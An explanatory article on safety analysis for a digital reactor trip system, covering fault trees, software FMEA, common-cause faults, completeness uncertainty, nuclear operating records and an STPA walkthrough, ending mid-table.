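# Bounding hazards when failure modes cannot be fully listed

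## Hazards, failures and what a fault tree assumes

Safety analysis studies how a system could cause harm, how likely the harm is and what would prevent it. In its quantitative form, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways a system's parts can go wrong, work out which combinations lead to an accident, and assign a probability to each. The total bounds the risk only if the list includes every important way of going wrong. For pumps, valves and relays, decades of operating records make the list reasonably good. Nobody has a method for completing the list for complex software, and the problem is harder still for components trained on data. Engineers have tried several substitutes for a complete list: analysis that starts from control actions, channels of different design, statistical bounds from testing, and plants that can survive an assumed failure.

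One example is a digital reactor trip system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions in it go out of limits. It has four identical divisions, each with its own sensors, power supply and computer. All four computers run the same program. Each division compares readings such as pressure and temperature with fixed limits and votes for a trip if a reading crosses its limit. Any two votes release the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The system can therefore still shut down the reactor when two divisions have failed, and a mistaken vote from a single division does not cause an unnecessary shutdown.

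A loss is an outcome that the designers must prevent, such as death or a release of radioactivity. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Here the hazard is a reactor that is still running when it should have shut down. Whether radioactivity then escapes depends on the cooling, the operators and the containment building.

A fault is a defect in a system, whether or not it has caused trouble yet, and a failure is the event in which the system stops doing its required work. *Research Information Letter 1002*, a survey of failure modes in digital safety systems by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), makes the same distinction and calls an unrecognised fault latent. Suppose the program in the trip system mishandles a pressure reading whenever a second reading arrives within the same few milliseconds. That fault has been in all four computers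 since installation. The failure occurs when the reactor needs to trip and the readings arrive in that pattern. Program logic does not wear out as a bearing does, so the NRC staff describe the system, rather than its logic, as failing when inputs trigger a logic fault already in it.

A failure mode is the way a failure shows itself. For example, a division may send no vote, a late vote or a vote without cause. A common-cause failure occurs when several redundant parts fail for the same reason. Possible causes include a flood in the equipment rooms, a technician miscalibrating all four sets of sensors, and the fault in the pressure reading.

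### Up from the parts, down from the event

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the failure modes of each component and traces the effect of each one upward through the system. If a pressure sensor in one division sticks at a normal reading, that division does not vote, but the other three still suffice. If the sensor sticks high, the division casts a false vote, which has no effect unless a second division also votes. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency turned away from risk calculations because an early one gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

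FMEA can also be quantitative. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, the NRC's text for its own training course, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) analyse two amplifiers in parallel, each of which fails with probability 10⁻³. If the system failed only when both amplifiers failed, and those failures were independent, its failure probability would be 10⁻⁶. In their table, however, only 90 per cent of each amplifier's failures are open circuits, for which the other amplifier can compensate. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier makes the system fail. The remaining 5 per cent represent 28 other modes, all of which they treat as fatal to the system for lack of anything better. The probabilities of the critical failures add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, two hundred times the figure for a double failure.

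This way of handling the remainder works without tracing the effects of the 28 modes one by one. It needs only a trustworthy figure for the amplifier's total failure rate. Experience with amplifiers provides that figure, but a new program has no such record.

A fault tree is a logic diagram that works in the opposite direction, tracing one unwanted event, the top event, down to combinations of basic failures. The analyst asks what would immediately cause the top event, then asks the same of each answer, and stops at parts for which failure data exist. Gates join the levels. Any one input to an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate requires all its inputs to occur. Vesely and colleagues insist on small steps because an analyst who jumps from "no signal out" to "no signal in" overlooks the case in which the component receives a signal but produces none.

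Boolean algebra then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that produce the top event. One of their worked trees has an AND gate at the top, which suggests that two separate things must go wrong. Read as a water supply with two pumps, P₁ and P₂, and one shared valve V, it comes to

(P₁ + P₂ + V) · (V + P₁ · P₂) = V + P₁ · P₂

where + means "or" and · means "and". The valve sits in both branches, so a closed valve stops the water on its own. Cut sets are good at exposing a shared weakness of this kind, provided the analyst has drawn it.

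Vesely and colleagues write that a fault tree covers "only the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst". They consider it impossible to list every failure mode, singly and in combination, for any system of some complexity. They also use "fault" more broadly than the definition above, to include events that involve no defect. In one example, a leaf of a drawbridge tips up without warning because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment, although the mechanism worked correctly. A later method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from commands of this kind.

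### The four divisions in numbers

The figures here are invented for illustration. Let each division fail to vote on 0.001 of the demands that arrive, and let the divisions fail independently of one another. The top event is "no trip on demand". A single surviving vote is too few, so at least three divisions must fail, and the minimal cut sets are the four possible trios:

T = A·B·C + A·B·D + A·C·D + B·C·D

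Each trio has probability 0.001³, or 10⁻⁹, and the four trios sum to 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one missed trip in 250 million demands. (The exact value, 4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴, is 3.997 × 10⁻⁹. The sum is slightly higher because it counts the case of four failures more than once.)

Suppose the shared program also has a fault, S, that disables all four divisions on one demand in 10,000. S enters the tree through an OR gate just below the top event, as a single-member cut set. It raises the probability of the top event to about 10⁻⁴ per demand, roughly 25,000 times the earlier figure, even though every entry in the original tree was correct.

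| Assumption (illustrative figures) | Probability of no trip on demand |
|---|---|
| Independent divisions, each failing with probability 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Independent divisions, each ten times more reliable | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Divisions at 0.001, plus the shared fault S | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Divisions ten times more reliable, plus S | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Divisions at 0.001 from all causes, worst possible dependence | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

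Better hardware improves the figure calculated from the tree a thousandfold but leaves the real total unchanged. Adding a fifth division that runs the same program wouldn't improve the real total either. The usual way to address S is diversity, which means using differently designed channels for the same function. How much diversity helps has to be determined from evidence.

The bottom row does not assume independence. If four divisions each fail on 0.001 of demands, there are on average 0.004 division failures per demand. A missed trip requires at least three of these failures, so trips can be missed on at most 0.004/3 of demands, or 1.3 × 10⁻³. That bound is more than 300,000 times larger than 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the whole difference depends on the claim that the divisions fail independently. Testing divisions one at a time does not support that claim. Vesely and colleagues give the general rule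 for an AND gate as P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If B always occurs when A does, the last factor is 1 and the second channel does not reduce the probability of failure.

They drew much the same lesson in 1981 from examples that did not involve software. Duplicating the parts inside a system boundary can reduce the probability of some events from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, but an event just outside the boundary with a probability of 10⁻⁴ is unaffected and now dominates. They held that when a calculation yields 10⁻¹⁶, the system will fail "in a way not considered". In their most everyday example, a system's hardware fails with probability 10⁻⁶ a month, and staff take the system out of service for five minutes every month to check it. Five minutes is about 10⁻⁴ of a month, so the check makes the system unavailable about a hundred times more than breakdowns do.

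Experience in spaceflight suggests that branches like S are real. In May 2007 six specialists met at Brookhaven National Laboratory to discuss reliability models for digital systems. According to the NRC's *Summary Report of the External Review Panel Meeting*, one of them attributed most of the NASA mission failures that involved digital control to system and software design errors, which were revealed when the software ran under conditions nobody had anticipated. The summary gives no count, so this is one reviewer's account more than data. The same reviewer thought ordinary fault trees might be adequate for safety systems with simple logic, but that control systems were much harder to model because of their feedback loops and human operators. A trip system is therefore close to the most favourable digital case for a fault tree.

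### Completeness uncertainty

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC and the plants it licenses, divides the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as the 0.001 for each division. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way to represent something. One example is digital instrumentation and control, whose failure modes are not fully understood. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out, such as the missing branch. A shared software fault can involve either model or completeness uncertainty. It is model uncertainty if the analyst has drawn S but cannot defend any number for it, and completeness uncertainty if S is not in the tree.

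Analysts know about some omissions. For example, a plant may have no earthquake model, or none for the periods when the reactor is shut down. The analyst can then extend the model, or show by a pessimistic calculation that the missing item is too small to affect the decision. Other omissions are unknown because nobody has recognised the mechanism, so analysts cannot do a pessimistic calculation for them. For those, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins. S moves from the unknown group to the known one when somebody thinks of it, but its effect on the reactor does not change.

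Deliberate omissions also need care. Under the guidance, an analyst may drop a failure mode that makes up less than 1 per cent of a component's total failure probability. Suppose S had a probability of only 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is half of one per cent of a division's 0.001, but still more than 1,000 times the 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the whole system. Drouin and colleagues also require that the dropped mode not differ in its effect on the system from the modes that stay in. A fault that silences four divisions at once does differ, so it must stay in, but the analyst can apply this condition only if they already know the fault has that effect.

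### Three things an engineer can bound

When engineers say they have bounded a hazard, they may have limited the set of hazards, the probability or the consequences, and an argument that limits one of these can easily be mistaken for an argument that limits another.

Bounding the set of hazards means showing that a short list covers everything worth preventing, even if the causes of each hazard cannot all be listed. Vesely and colleagues recount that analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three fault trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a launch caused by a fault, and that these led them to examine the whole system. For the trip system, the hazard "the reactor should have shut down and is still running" covers every cause of a failure to trip, including S, even if nobody has thought of S, but it does not show how likely any of those causes is.

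A probability bound, such as the 1.3 × 10⁻³ in the table, is an upper limit on how often the hazard arises, whatever the cause. It doesn't require a list of failure modes, but it does need a sound figure for how often a single division fails from all causes, including software.

Limiting the consequences means ensuring that the hazard does little harm if it arises. Drouin and colleagues let an analyst drop explosions from the model, regardless of how often they occur, when worst-case calculations show that no possible explosion could damage the plant's equipment.

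An analyst who wants to know the size of a risk, not just dismiss it, needs upper bounds on both its likelihood and its consequences. Using such bounds can place heavy demands on the rest of the plant. The analyst's bounding probability for an operator error is 1. Treating the trip software the same way would mean assuming it fails on every demand. The four divisions would then provide no protection, and some other part of the plant would have to contain the radioactivity.

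For digital systems built to a written design, the question is which of these limits an engineer can establish without a complete list of failure modes, and how tight those limits are. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, have no written design to analyse, so a second question is how much of the same reasoning still holds for them.

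## Why the failure modes of software cannot be listed

A relay has only a few failure modes, such as sticking open or sticking closed. In *Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance*, Betancourt, Birla and colleagues (2011), who worked for the NRC and the French nuclear safety institute (IRSN), use such parts to explain why FMEA works for older control equipment but does not carry over to software. Relays fail mostly through wear, in ways that manufacturers know from long experience, and the effects spread along wires shown on a drawing. Older circuits also had to fit on boards of limited size, which kept designs simple enough to check thoroughly, so design mistakes caused few failures compared with wear.

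Software faults are mistakes, such as a wrong variable name, a missing statement or a requirement that nobody wrote down. Each stays hidden until some combination of inputs, internal state and surroundings triggers it. Moving the logic from a processor into a specially configured chip does not remove the problem, and NASA engineers cited by Betancourt and colleagues still found logic errors common in spaceflight circuits. Betancourt and colleagues call both forms "complex logic", meaning logic that engineers cannot practicably show to be correct in all its behaviour by verification alone.

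### Counting the cases

A hypothetical trip program reads three sensors, each of which reports one of 1,024 values. There are 1,024³ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and a test rig that runs a million cases a second can test them all in 18 minutes. If the program also uses the previous reading from each sensor, to calculate how fast the pressure is rising, the number of cases is squared to about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and the same rig would take 36,500 years. If it uses one more past reading from each sensor, the rig would take about 40 trillion years.

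Real protection systems are larger. Betancourt and colleagues assume 50 analogue inputs with 100 possible values each, both fewer than is typical, and ignore memory. That still gives 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, cases. A computer that handled 10¹⁰ cases a second would need 10⁹⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10⁸² years.

The number of possible faults is even larger. In each case the trip output is either right or wrong, so at least 10¹⁰⁰ different faulty programs go wrong in exactly one case, and many more go wrong in several. If the program has a memory, the number has no upper limit, because someone can always add another faulty program to a finite list by delaying the faulty behaviour for one more tick of the clock.

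These figures rule out trying every case, but engineers can still reason about many cases at once. Testers do not try every safe pressure, because a correct program treats them all alike. However, a fault may make the program treat one of them differently. A mathematical proof can cover every input without running the program, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong.

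A carefully developed safety program contains very few of the possible faults. Nobody knows which ones, because engineers would have corrected any they knew about. Long use does not necessarily reveal them either. Betancourt and colleagues mention software for navigating from Earth to Mars that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used for 30 years and occasionally revised. The number of defects found had not fallen over that period.

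### Grouping the faults

Grouping faults by the mistake behind them can shorten the list, but the four groups that Betancourt and colleagues consider are too vague for FMEA. The groups are a missing or wrong requirement, an incorrectly translated requirement, an added function that nobody specified, and a faulty bought-in component. An analyst who knows that a relay is stuck open can work out what the rest of the circuit will do, but an analyst who knows only that a programmer added an unspecified function cannot work out its effects, because the function could do almost anything.

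The analyst can instead group faults by what a software module does wrong. The module may act at the wrong time, produce a wrong value, do something unwanted or interfere with another module. These groups describe behaviour, but the analyst still has to trace its effects through the program. A late result can be harmless or disastrous depending on how the computer schedules its other tasks. A module may also write outside its area of memory and corrupt a value that another module does not use until six months later, even though the design documents show no connection between the two.

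Nobody can trace all these possibilities, so the analyst has to assume that each could disable the safety function. The FMEA then shows only that a huge number of faults might stop the reactor from tripping, which the analyst already knew.

### Four cases and a counterexample

Betancourt and colleagues illustrate the argument with four faults that caused accidents or came close to doing so.

In January 1990 a computer at the Bruce-4 reactor in Canada was positioning the refuelling machine when it paused to deal with a minor fault elsewhere in the plant. It had stored the wrong return address, so it resumed at the wrong place in its program. The refuelling machine, locked onto a fuel channel, released its brake and dropped its refuelling assembly by about 0.9 metres. The damage led to a small loss of coolant. In the same month a misplaced "break" statement, an instruction that ends a branch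 in the C programming language, caused a major outage of AT&T's national telephone network.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost all its guidance and attitude data 37 seconds after the start of the main engine ignition sequence, then destroyed itself. Its inertial reference software had failed while converting a number to an integer format too small to hold it.

The fourth fault, discovered in May 2005, was in every channel of the calculators that protect the core of the Palo Verde 2 reactor in Arizona. If both redundant input cards in a channel failed, the channel was supposed to trip. Because of a mistranslated requirement, the software instead used the last good reading, which could have hidden the need for a trip.

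Betancourt and colleagues argue that FMEA could not have found any of these faults, because it does not examine the source code and gives the analyst no reason to single out the real fault from all the others. They did not carry out an FMEA on the four systems, so this is a judgement about the method. Only the Palo Verde calculators met nuclear safety standards, although Betancourt and colleagues think that faults like the other three could also occur in safety-grade equipment. Their argument is also limited to finding causes. An analyst who assumed that Ariane's inertial system might send no usable data could have foreseen the loss of the rocket without knowing anything about number formats. That would have shown where the rocket needed protection, but not that the software contained a fault.

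They conclude that FMEA makes only a "marginal" contribution when a regulator wants assurance that complex logic is safe. They do not extend this conclusion to design work, where other engineers had reported benefits. Peter Goddard, who developed methods of software FMEA, told the NRC that its purpose was to check that the software would detect a problem and keep the system safe, whatever the cause. He found it more effective for a whole system than for detailed code. He estimated that a system that takes six weeks to analyse as a whole would take six or seven months of labour to analyse at the level of detailed code.

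A result from South Korea is evidence to the contrary. When the Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute built a digital reactor protection system, it began its software analysis from hazards, using a form of hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which analysts ask what would happen if the system departed from its intended behaviour. The analysts identified the part of the software that could lead to the most serious hazard, a failure to trip on demand, and drew a fault tree through its logic. The tree revealed a defect that both testing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, had missed.

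Starting from one hazard made the search small enough to carry out. The institute acknowledged that the tree duplicated other work, since the HAZOP could have been extended to look for causes, but considered the duplication worthwhile. The result is good evidence that a fault tree can find a software fault, but it covers only one small, critical module, and finding one fault does not show that none remain. Betancourt and colleagues also ask whether it would be better to accept that testing and verification will miss such faults and add more techniques, or to fix the weakness that caused them to miss this one.

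### Eleven lists and nine modes

Before giving up on listing failure modes, NRC staff collected existing lists. *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (Research Information Letter 1002) draws on expert interviews and more than 150 documents. The staff found eleven sets of failure modes from the nuclear, car and space industries, each with two to nine entries. Some sets describe a whole system and others a single task inside a processor. Several entries, such as "priority errors", are causes rather than failure modes.

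The staff took IRSN's four module-level modes as a reference and tried to fit the entries in the other ten sets into them. Most fitted, but intermittent and erratic outputs did not, and partly because of them the staff expanded the four modes to nine. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Generic failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| No output on demand | The pressure crosses its limit and a division casts no vote |
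| Output without demand | A division votes for a trip while all readings are normal |
| Incorrect value | A pressure display sticks at its previous reading |
| Output at the wrong time | A vote arrives too late to prevent damage |
| Output too short or too long | A controller holds a valve open for too long |
| Intermittent output | A loose connection interrupts a signal now and then |
| Fluttering output | An unstable controller drives a valve rapidly back and forth |
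| Interference | One system delays another system's response |
| Byzantine behaviour | A division reports a vote to one neighbour and no vote to another |

The NRC staff thought this set could help engineers write a system's design basis and diagnose poor performance in operation, but was unsuitable for deciding how safe a system is. A reviewer needs a complete set to be sure that an analysis has not missed a critical condition, and a particular system may have modes outside the set and be incapable of some of the nine in it. Michael Holloway, one of the experts, said of any moderately complex system that "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". Knowing how often each mode occurred in the past would not help much, because new systems and their surroundings differ too much from old ones.

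The staff also found six distinct methods of software FMEA, all adapted from hardware methods, and saw no sound technical basis for requiring plants to use any of them. They counted the Korean work as software FMEA, although Betancourt and colleagues call it a fault tree, and noted that the institute did not claim it would scale up to the systems in new reactor designs. Plants had also seen digital systems behave unexpectedly even after extensive FMEAs, so the industry paid for research into other kinds of hazard analysis.

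### Effects can be classified, causes cannot be listed

A short list of failure modes can still be complete in a limited sense. At any moment, a division's trip vote is either on or off, and only one of these is correct, so the vote can be wrong in only two ways: off when it should be on, or on when it should be off. A late vote is off for a time when it should be on, and a fluttering vote keeps switching between right and wrong. These two classes cover the effect on that vote of every fault the program could contain, including faults nobody has imagined, because they classify the possible outputs, whatever the cause. The causes themselves cannot be classified in a similar way, so any list of them may omit a mistake that nobody has thought of yet.

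At a given moment, a fluttering or intermittent output could count as a special case of one of the first four modes in the NRC staff's set. The staff list it separately because its consequences, or the way to recover from it, could be different.

This kind of completeness depends on knowing all the outputs. If a faulty module disturbs another system through a shared data link that nobody has counted as an output, the effect falls outside the classes. It also depends on knowing what each output should be. The Palo Verde fault originated in the software's specification, so comparing the software's behaviour with that specification would not have revealed it.

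More detailed classes of failure help with some questions but make it harder to be sure the set is complete. According to the NRC staff, many companies in industries such as aerospace and car manufacturing use only two or three classes early in design, for example "function not provided when required". The staff considered these too coarse for judging a nuclear safety system.

Broad classes are most useful when a designer wants to know whether the plant can tolerate a wrong output. The designer can ask what happens if a vote is missing and add protection, without knowing why it might be missing. Broad classes also give risk analysts in different countries a common vocabulary. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) produced a taxonomy for this purpose, which Liu and Ma of Idaho National Laboratory review in the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control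 System Reliability* (June 2026).

The NEA taxonomy has five levels, from the whole system down through divisions, units and modules to basic components such as microprocessors. The lower levels have many failure modes. A module that acquires data may supply a wrong value, no value, or a value wrongly marked as valid, and a voting module may vote wrongly or not at all. In a trip system, these lead to two main outcomes, a failure to act and an unwanted action, and a further category covers harm to other functions. An analyst can therefore choose a level of detail and still connect failures at that level to the top event of a fault tree.

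Liu and Ma also describe gaps in the taxonomy. The contributing organisations disagreed about how much detail to include, and some treated common-cause failure as a combination of modes while others gave it its own category. The organisations paid more attention to hardware than to software. The taxonomy suits protection systems better than control systems, which have more functions and depend on feedback.

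Classifying failures by their effects cannot show whether the program running in four redundant divisions contains a shared fault, because a shared fault is a cause. The NRC's *Software-Related Uncertainties in the Assurance of Digital Safety Systems* (2011) describes a dispute over such faults. Some in the industry argued that identical software was not a significant common cause of failure if developers had taken defensive measures, such as giving each task a fixed share of the computer's resources. NRC staff considered the evidence insufficient.

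For the same document, interviewers spoke to more than 30 specialists in seven countries, ten of whom met for two days. The specialists advised that claims of complete certainty about such complex systems would not be credible, and that neither testing nor an audit of the development process was enough alone. The NRC staff recommended combining different kinds of evidence, each covering gaps in the others. Where the combined evidence still could not show that the remaining uncertainty was harmless, they wanted separate protection that did not depend on complex software.

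### The operating record

Records of past failures could show which faults have mattered in practice, though not every fault that might matter in future. The 2026 NRC study contains two counts of its own from US nuclear plants and reviews earlier ones, including work by Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body.

| Records examined | Period | Digital events | Breakdown |
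|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that plants must send to the NRC | 2016–2023 | 43 | 23 hardware, 20 software |
| Industry database | 1997–2023 | 636 possible | 489 hardware, 178 software, 31 of them in both groups |
| Reports to the NRC, studied by Brookhaven | 2005–2016 | 97 | 18 possible or confirmed common-cause failures |
| Industry and NRC reports, studied by EPRI | 1987–2006 | 322 | 104 with a defect common to redundant equipment |

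Software was involved in 47 per cent of the events in the recent mandatory reports, but only 28 per cent of those in the industry database. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the mandatory reports cover events that matter to the regulator, while more than half of the events in the database concern radiation monitors and plant computers, which risk models generally leave out. Most of the database entries also lack a useful diagnosis, so Liu and Ma had to record the cause as unknown for 433 of the 489 hardware events and 109 of the 178 software events.

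Even the division between hardware and software failures is uncertain. Betancourt and colleagues treat the 2005 event at Palo Verde as a software fault, whereas Liu and Ma, reviewing the Brookhaven work, call it a hardware failure. Both descriptions have some basis, because the faulty software response would have mattered only after two input cards had failed.

In the mandatory reports, digital events rose from five in 2016 to eight in 2023, while the total number of events fell from 364 to 144. The digital share therefore rose fourfold, from 1.4 per cent to 5.6 per cent, although there were only three more digital events. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips over the eight years. In each of these trips the reactor shut down, so they provide little evidence of how often a digital system fails to shut a reactor down when it should.

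The EPRI figures are more directly relevant to the four-division problem. Of the 49 events in safety-related systems, 27 involved a defect that redundant channels shared. None of these 27 disabled a whole safety system. In the only potential failure of a whole system that EPRI linked to software, an automatic self-test could have blocked the signal for emergency cooling water under certain conditions, although operators could have stepped in.

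How reassuring that is depends on how often the systems had to act, because zero failures in a million demands is much stronger evidence than zero in ten. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by some measure of exposure, such as demands or hours in service. The NRC has both numbers for older equipment. In the records it used, bistables, which switch when a reading crosses its limit, failed 55 times in 102,094 demands, or about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. EPRI had no comparable count of demands for digital safety systems, which seldom receive a real one.

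The industry database has a similar gap. Its annual count of possible digital failures fell from 57 in 2001 to two in 2023, but without the number of digital systems installed in each year, nobody can work out how much the failure rate changed.

Risk analysts often account for shared failures with an assumed number, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that strike all its counterparts at once. An earlier NRC study had no suitable data from nuclear plants, so it tried three values on a digital system that starts the emergency injection of cooling water. The probability that the system was unavailable was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ with a beta factor of 0.01, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ with 0.1, and 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ with 0.2. The highest result was about 25 times the lowest. EPRI has since proposed a general value of 0.05, based on pooled data and on condition that designers follow its engineering framework.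 A study funded by the US Department of Energy used about 0.17 and 0.21 for the processors in a reactor trip system.

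## How STPA derives hazards from control actions

STPA produces a list of commands that would put the system in a hazardous state and, for each one, reasons why it might occur. This helps engineers see what to change, which a beta factor does not, but STPA doesn't quantify shared failures as a beta factor does. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology based the method on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her model of accidents, in which losses come from inadequate control.

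### Losses without a failed component

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the model with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. In its account, engines slowed the craft's descent, and software had to shut them off at touchdown. The leg sensors that detected touchdown also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements omitted this. The software was not supposed to be running at that point, but its engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. It registered the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

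The sensors behaved normally and the software met its written requirements, so no component had failed in the ordinary sense. The missing requirement was a fault in how the parts worked together, and an analyst who asks how each part might break has no reason to look there.

A more everyday case comes from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

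Leveson and Thomas argue that studying components separately works when they act independently, behave the same alone as together, form no feedback loops and interact in ways an analyst can examine two components at a time. Older electromechanical equipment came close enough to these conditions, but systems that depend on software often do not.

STAMP therefore describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, either a person or a machine, gives commands to a process. The controller uses a control algorithm to choose commands based on its process model, which is its stored representation of the process's state. Feedback keeps this model up to date. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the lander's loss around such a loop. Vibration in the legs produced a touchdown signal in mid-air, which made the process model wrong. The computer then gave the command to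 disable the thrusters, and the craft crashed. In STAMP, broken components are still one of several reasons why control can be inadequate.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA turns this model into a procedure with four steps. In the first, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to prevent, and the analyst works out which states of the system could lead to them. For the reactor trip system with four divisions, the losses might be:

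- L-1: People die or suffer injury from radiation.
- L-2: Radioactivity contaminates the surroundings.
- L-3: The plant stops generating power.

Two hazards lead to these losses:

- H-1: The reactor keeps running when conditions in it are out of limits [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-2: The reactor stands idle when it could run normally [L-3].

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe the state of the whole system without naming components, to avoid vague words such as "unsafe", and to keep to about seven to ten hazards, so that a reviewer can see what is missing. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint on the system. For H-1, the constraint is that the reactor must shut down when conditions go out of limits. The analyst can add constraints in case the hazard occurs anyway, for example that the plant must detect a missed trip and limit the damage.

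Song (2012), in *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, applied STPA to a real trip system at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario. The system has three channels, and two must trip to shut down the reactor. Song defines the hazard as the reactor failing to trip in the required time when conditions call for at least two channel trips. This wording ties the hazard to the channels, so it could exclude a dangerous condition that the designers never meant to trip a channel. Leveson and Thomas leave components out of hazard definitions to avoid this kind of narrowing.

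The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what can command what, and what feedback comes back. A simplified version for the four-division system has two controllers.

| Controller | Commands | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Trip by hand, take a division out of service, change a limit, reset after a trip | Trip logic and reactor | Displays, alarms, status of each division |
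| Trip logic (the four divisions and the vote) | Trip | Rod release mechanism and reactor | Pressure and temperature readings |

The structure shows control relationships rather than physical wiring. An entry under "commands" means only that the command can be given, and the analyst does not assume that anyone will give it correctly or that the process will respond as commanded. Treating the four divisions as one controller keeps the first version small, and the analyst can split them up later.

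Drawing the structure can already expose a flaw. Suppose the operators must never take a division out of service while another is out. They can obey that rule only if they know which divisions are in service, so the design has to provide that information. A controller can also be a controlled process in another loop. At Darlington, each trip computer controls the reactor, and operators control the trip computer with a pushbutton and a keyswitch. Each computer also has a watchdog, a separate circuit that trips the channel if the computer stops sending it a regular signal.

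### When a trip command is unsafe

In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or holds it too long. The next table applies these to the trip logic's "trip" command. The entries are illustrative, and X stands for a time the designers have to set.

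| How the command is unsafe | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reactor is running and the pressure is above its limit | H-1 |
| Given | The reactor is running and every reading is normal | H-2 |
| Given too late | The pressure crossed its limit more than X seconds ago | H-1 |
| Given too early | A coolant flow reading has dipped, but not for long enough to count as a loss of flow | H-2 |
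| Stopped too soon | The mechanism has not yet released the rods | H-1 |
| Held too long | The operators have dealt with the cause and are ready to restart | H-2 |

The context matters because nobody would build a command into the plant if it were unsafe in every situation. The analyst assumes the worst about everything else, so an entry stays in the table even if another safeguard would probably prevent the loss. For example, the first row stays even though the operators can trip the reactor by hand.

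Each entry becomes a constraint on the controller when the analyst turns it around. The rows for a late command and for one that stops too soon give:

- C-1: The trip logic must give the trip command within X seconds of the pressure crossing its limit.
- C-2: The trip logic must keep giving the trip command until the mechanism has released the rods.

Darlington's design has a feature that serves the purpose of C-2. If a channel trip lasts longer than a set time, the computer locks it in. Only an operator can clear it, and only after all the readings that triggered the trip have returned to normal. But this remedy adds work in another control loop, because clearing a trip is a new command that someone can give at the wrong moment. Song's analysis lists this as an unsafe control action.

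### Why an unsafe command might occur

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a correct command might not take effect. Leveson and Thomas direct the analyst to look for causes in four places in the control loop: the controller, its feedback, the path from the controller to the process, and the process.

If the pressure is above its limit and the reactor does not trip, the controller may be at fault, for example because the shared program mishandles two readings that arrive together. The feedback may be wrong because a technician has miscalibrated all four sets of sensors. The trip logic may give the command, but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the release mechanism. Or the mechanism may release the rods, but they jam on the way into the core.

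A scenario should connect these causes to the context and the hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "sensor failure" on their own, because an analyst who does this will miss combinations of causes and is in effect doing FMEA.

Leveson and Thomas also supply prompts for each place in the control loop. One concerns controllers that fall back on a default value when feedback stops. The calculators at Palo Verde 2 did something similar when they fell back on the last good reading. The prompt would have given an analyst a reason to ask what a channel did without fresh readings. However, Leveson and Thomas wrote their handbook more than a decade after the discovery at Palo Verde, so the match does not test the method.

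The fault in the shared trip program is harder to find this way. Another prompt covers controllers that receive correct feedback but interpret it wrongly. This includes the fault, but it is too broad to show what goes wrong when two readings arrive together. To find that out, someone has to read the program or know how it handles its inputs.

### The argument for completeness

The first three steps can support a claim of completeness that a fault tree cannot. A system has a finite number of control actions, and each can be unsafe in only a fixed number of ways. If the contexts come from a finite list of variables, each with a finite number of values, an analyst or a computer can check every combination and miss no unsafe control action.

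Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives STPA a formal mathematical structure of this kind, with a procedure in two parts. One part finds the states in which giving a command is hazardous, and the other finds the states in which withholding it is hazardous. If the variables have k₁, k₂, … kₘ possible values, the number of contexts is

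N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ

and each command raises 2N questions.

In an example for the trip command, pressure and temperature are each either normal or over their limits, and the reactor is either running or shut down. This gives eight contexts. In each, the analyst asks whether giving the command would create a hazard and whether withholding it would, for 16 questions in total. If the trip system has already shut the reactor down, neither giving nor withholding the command creates a hazard, so hazards can arise only in the four contexts where the reactor is running.

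| Pressure | Temperature | Giving "trip" | Withholding "trip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | H-2 | No hazard |
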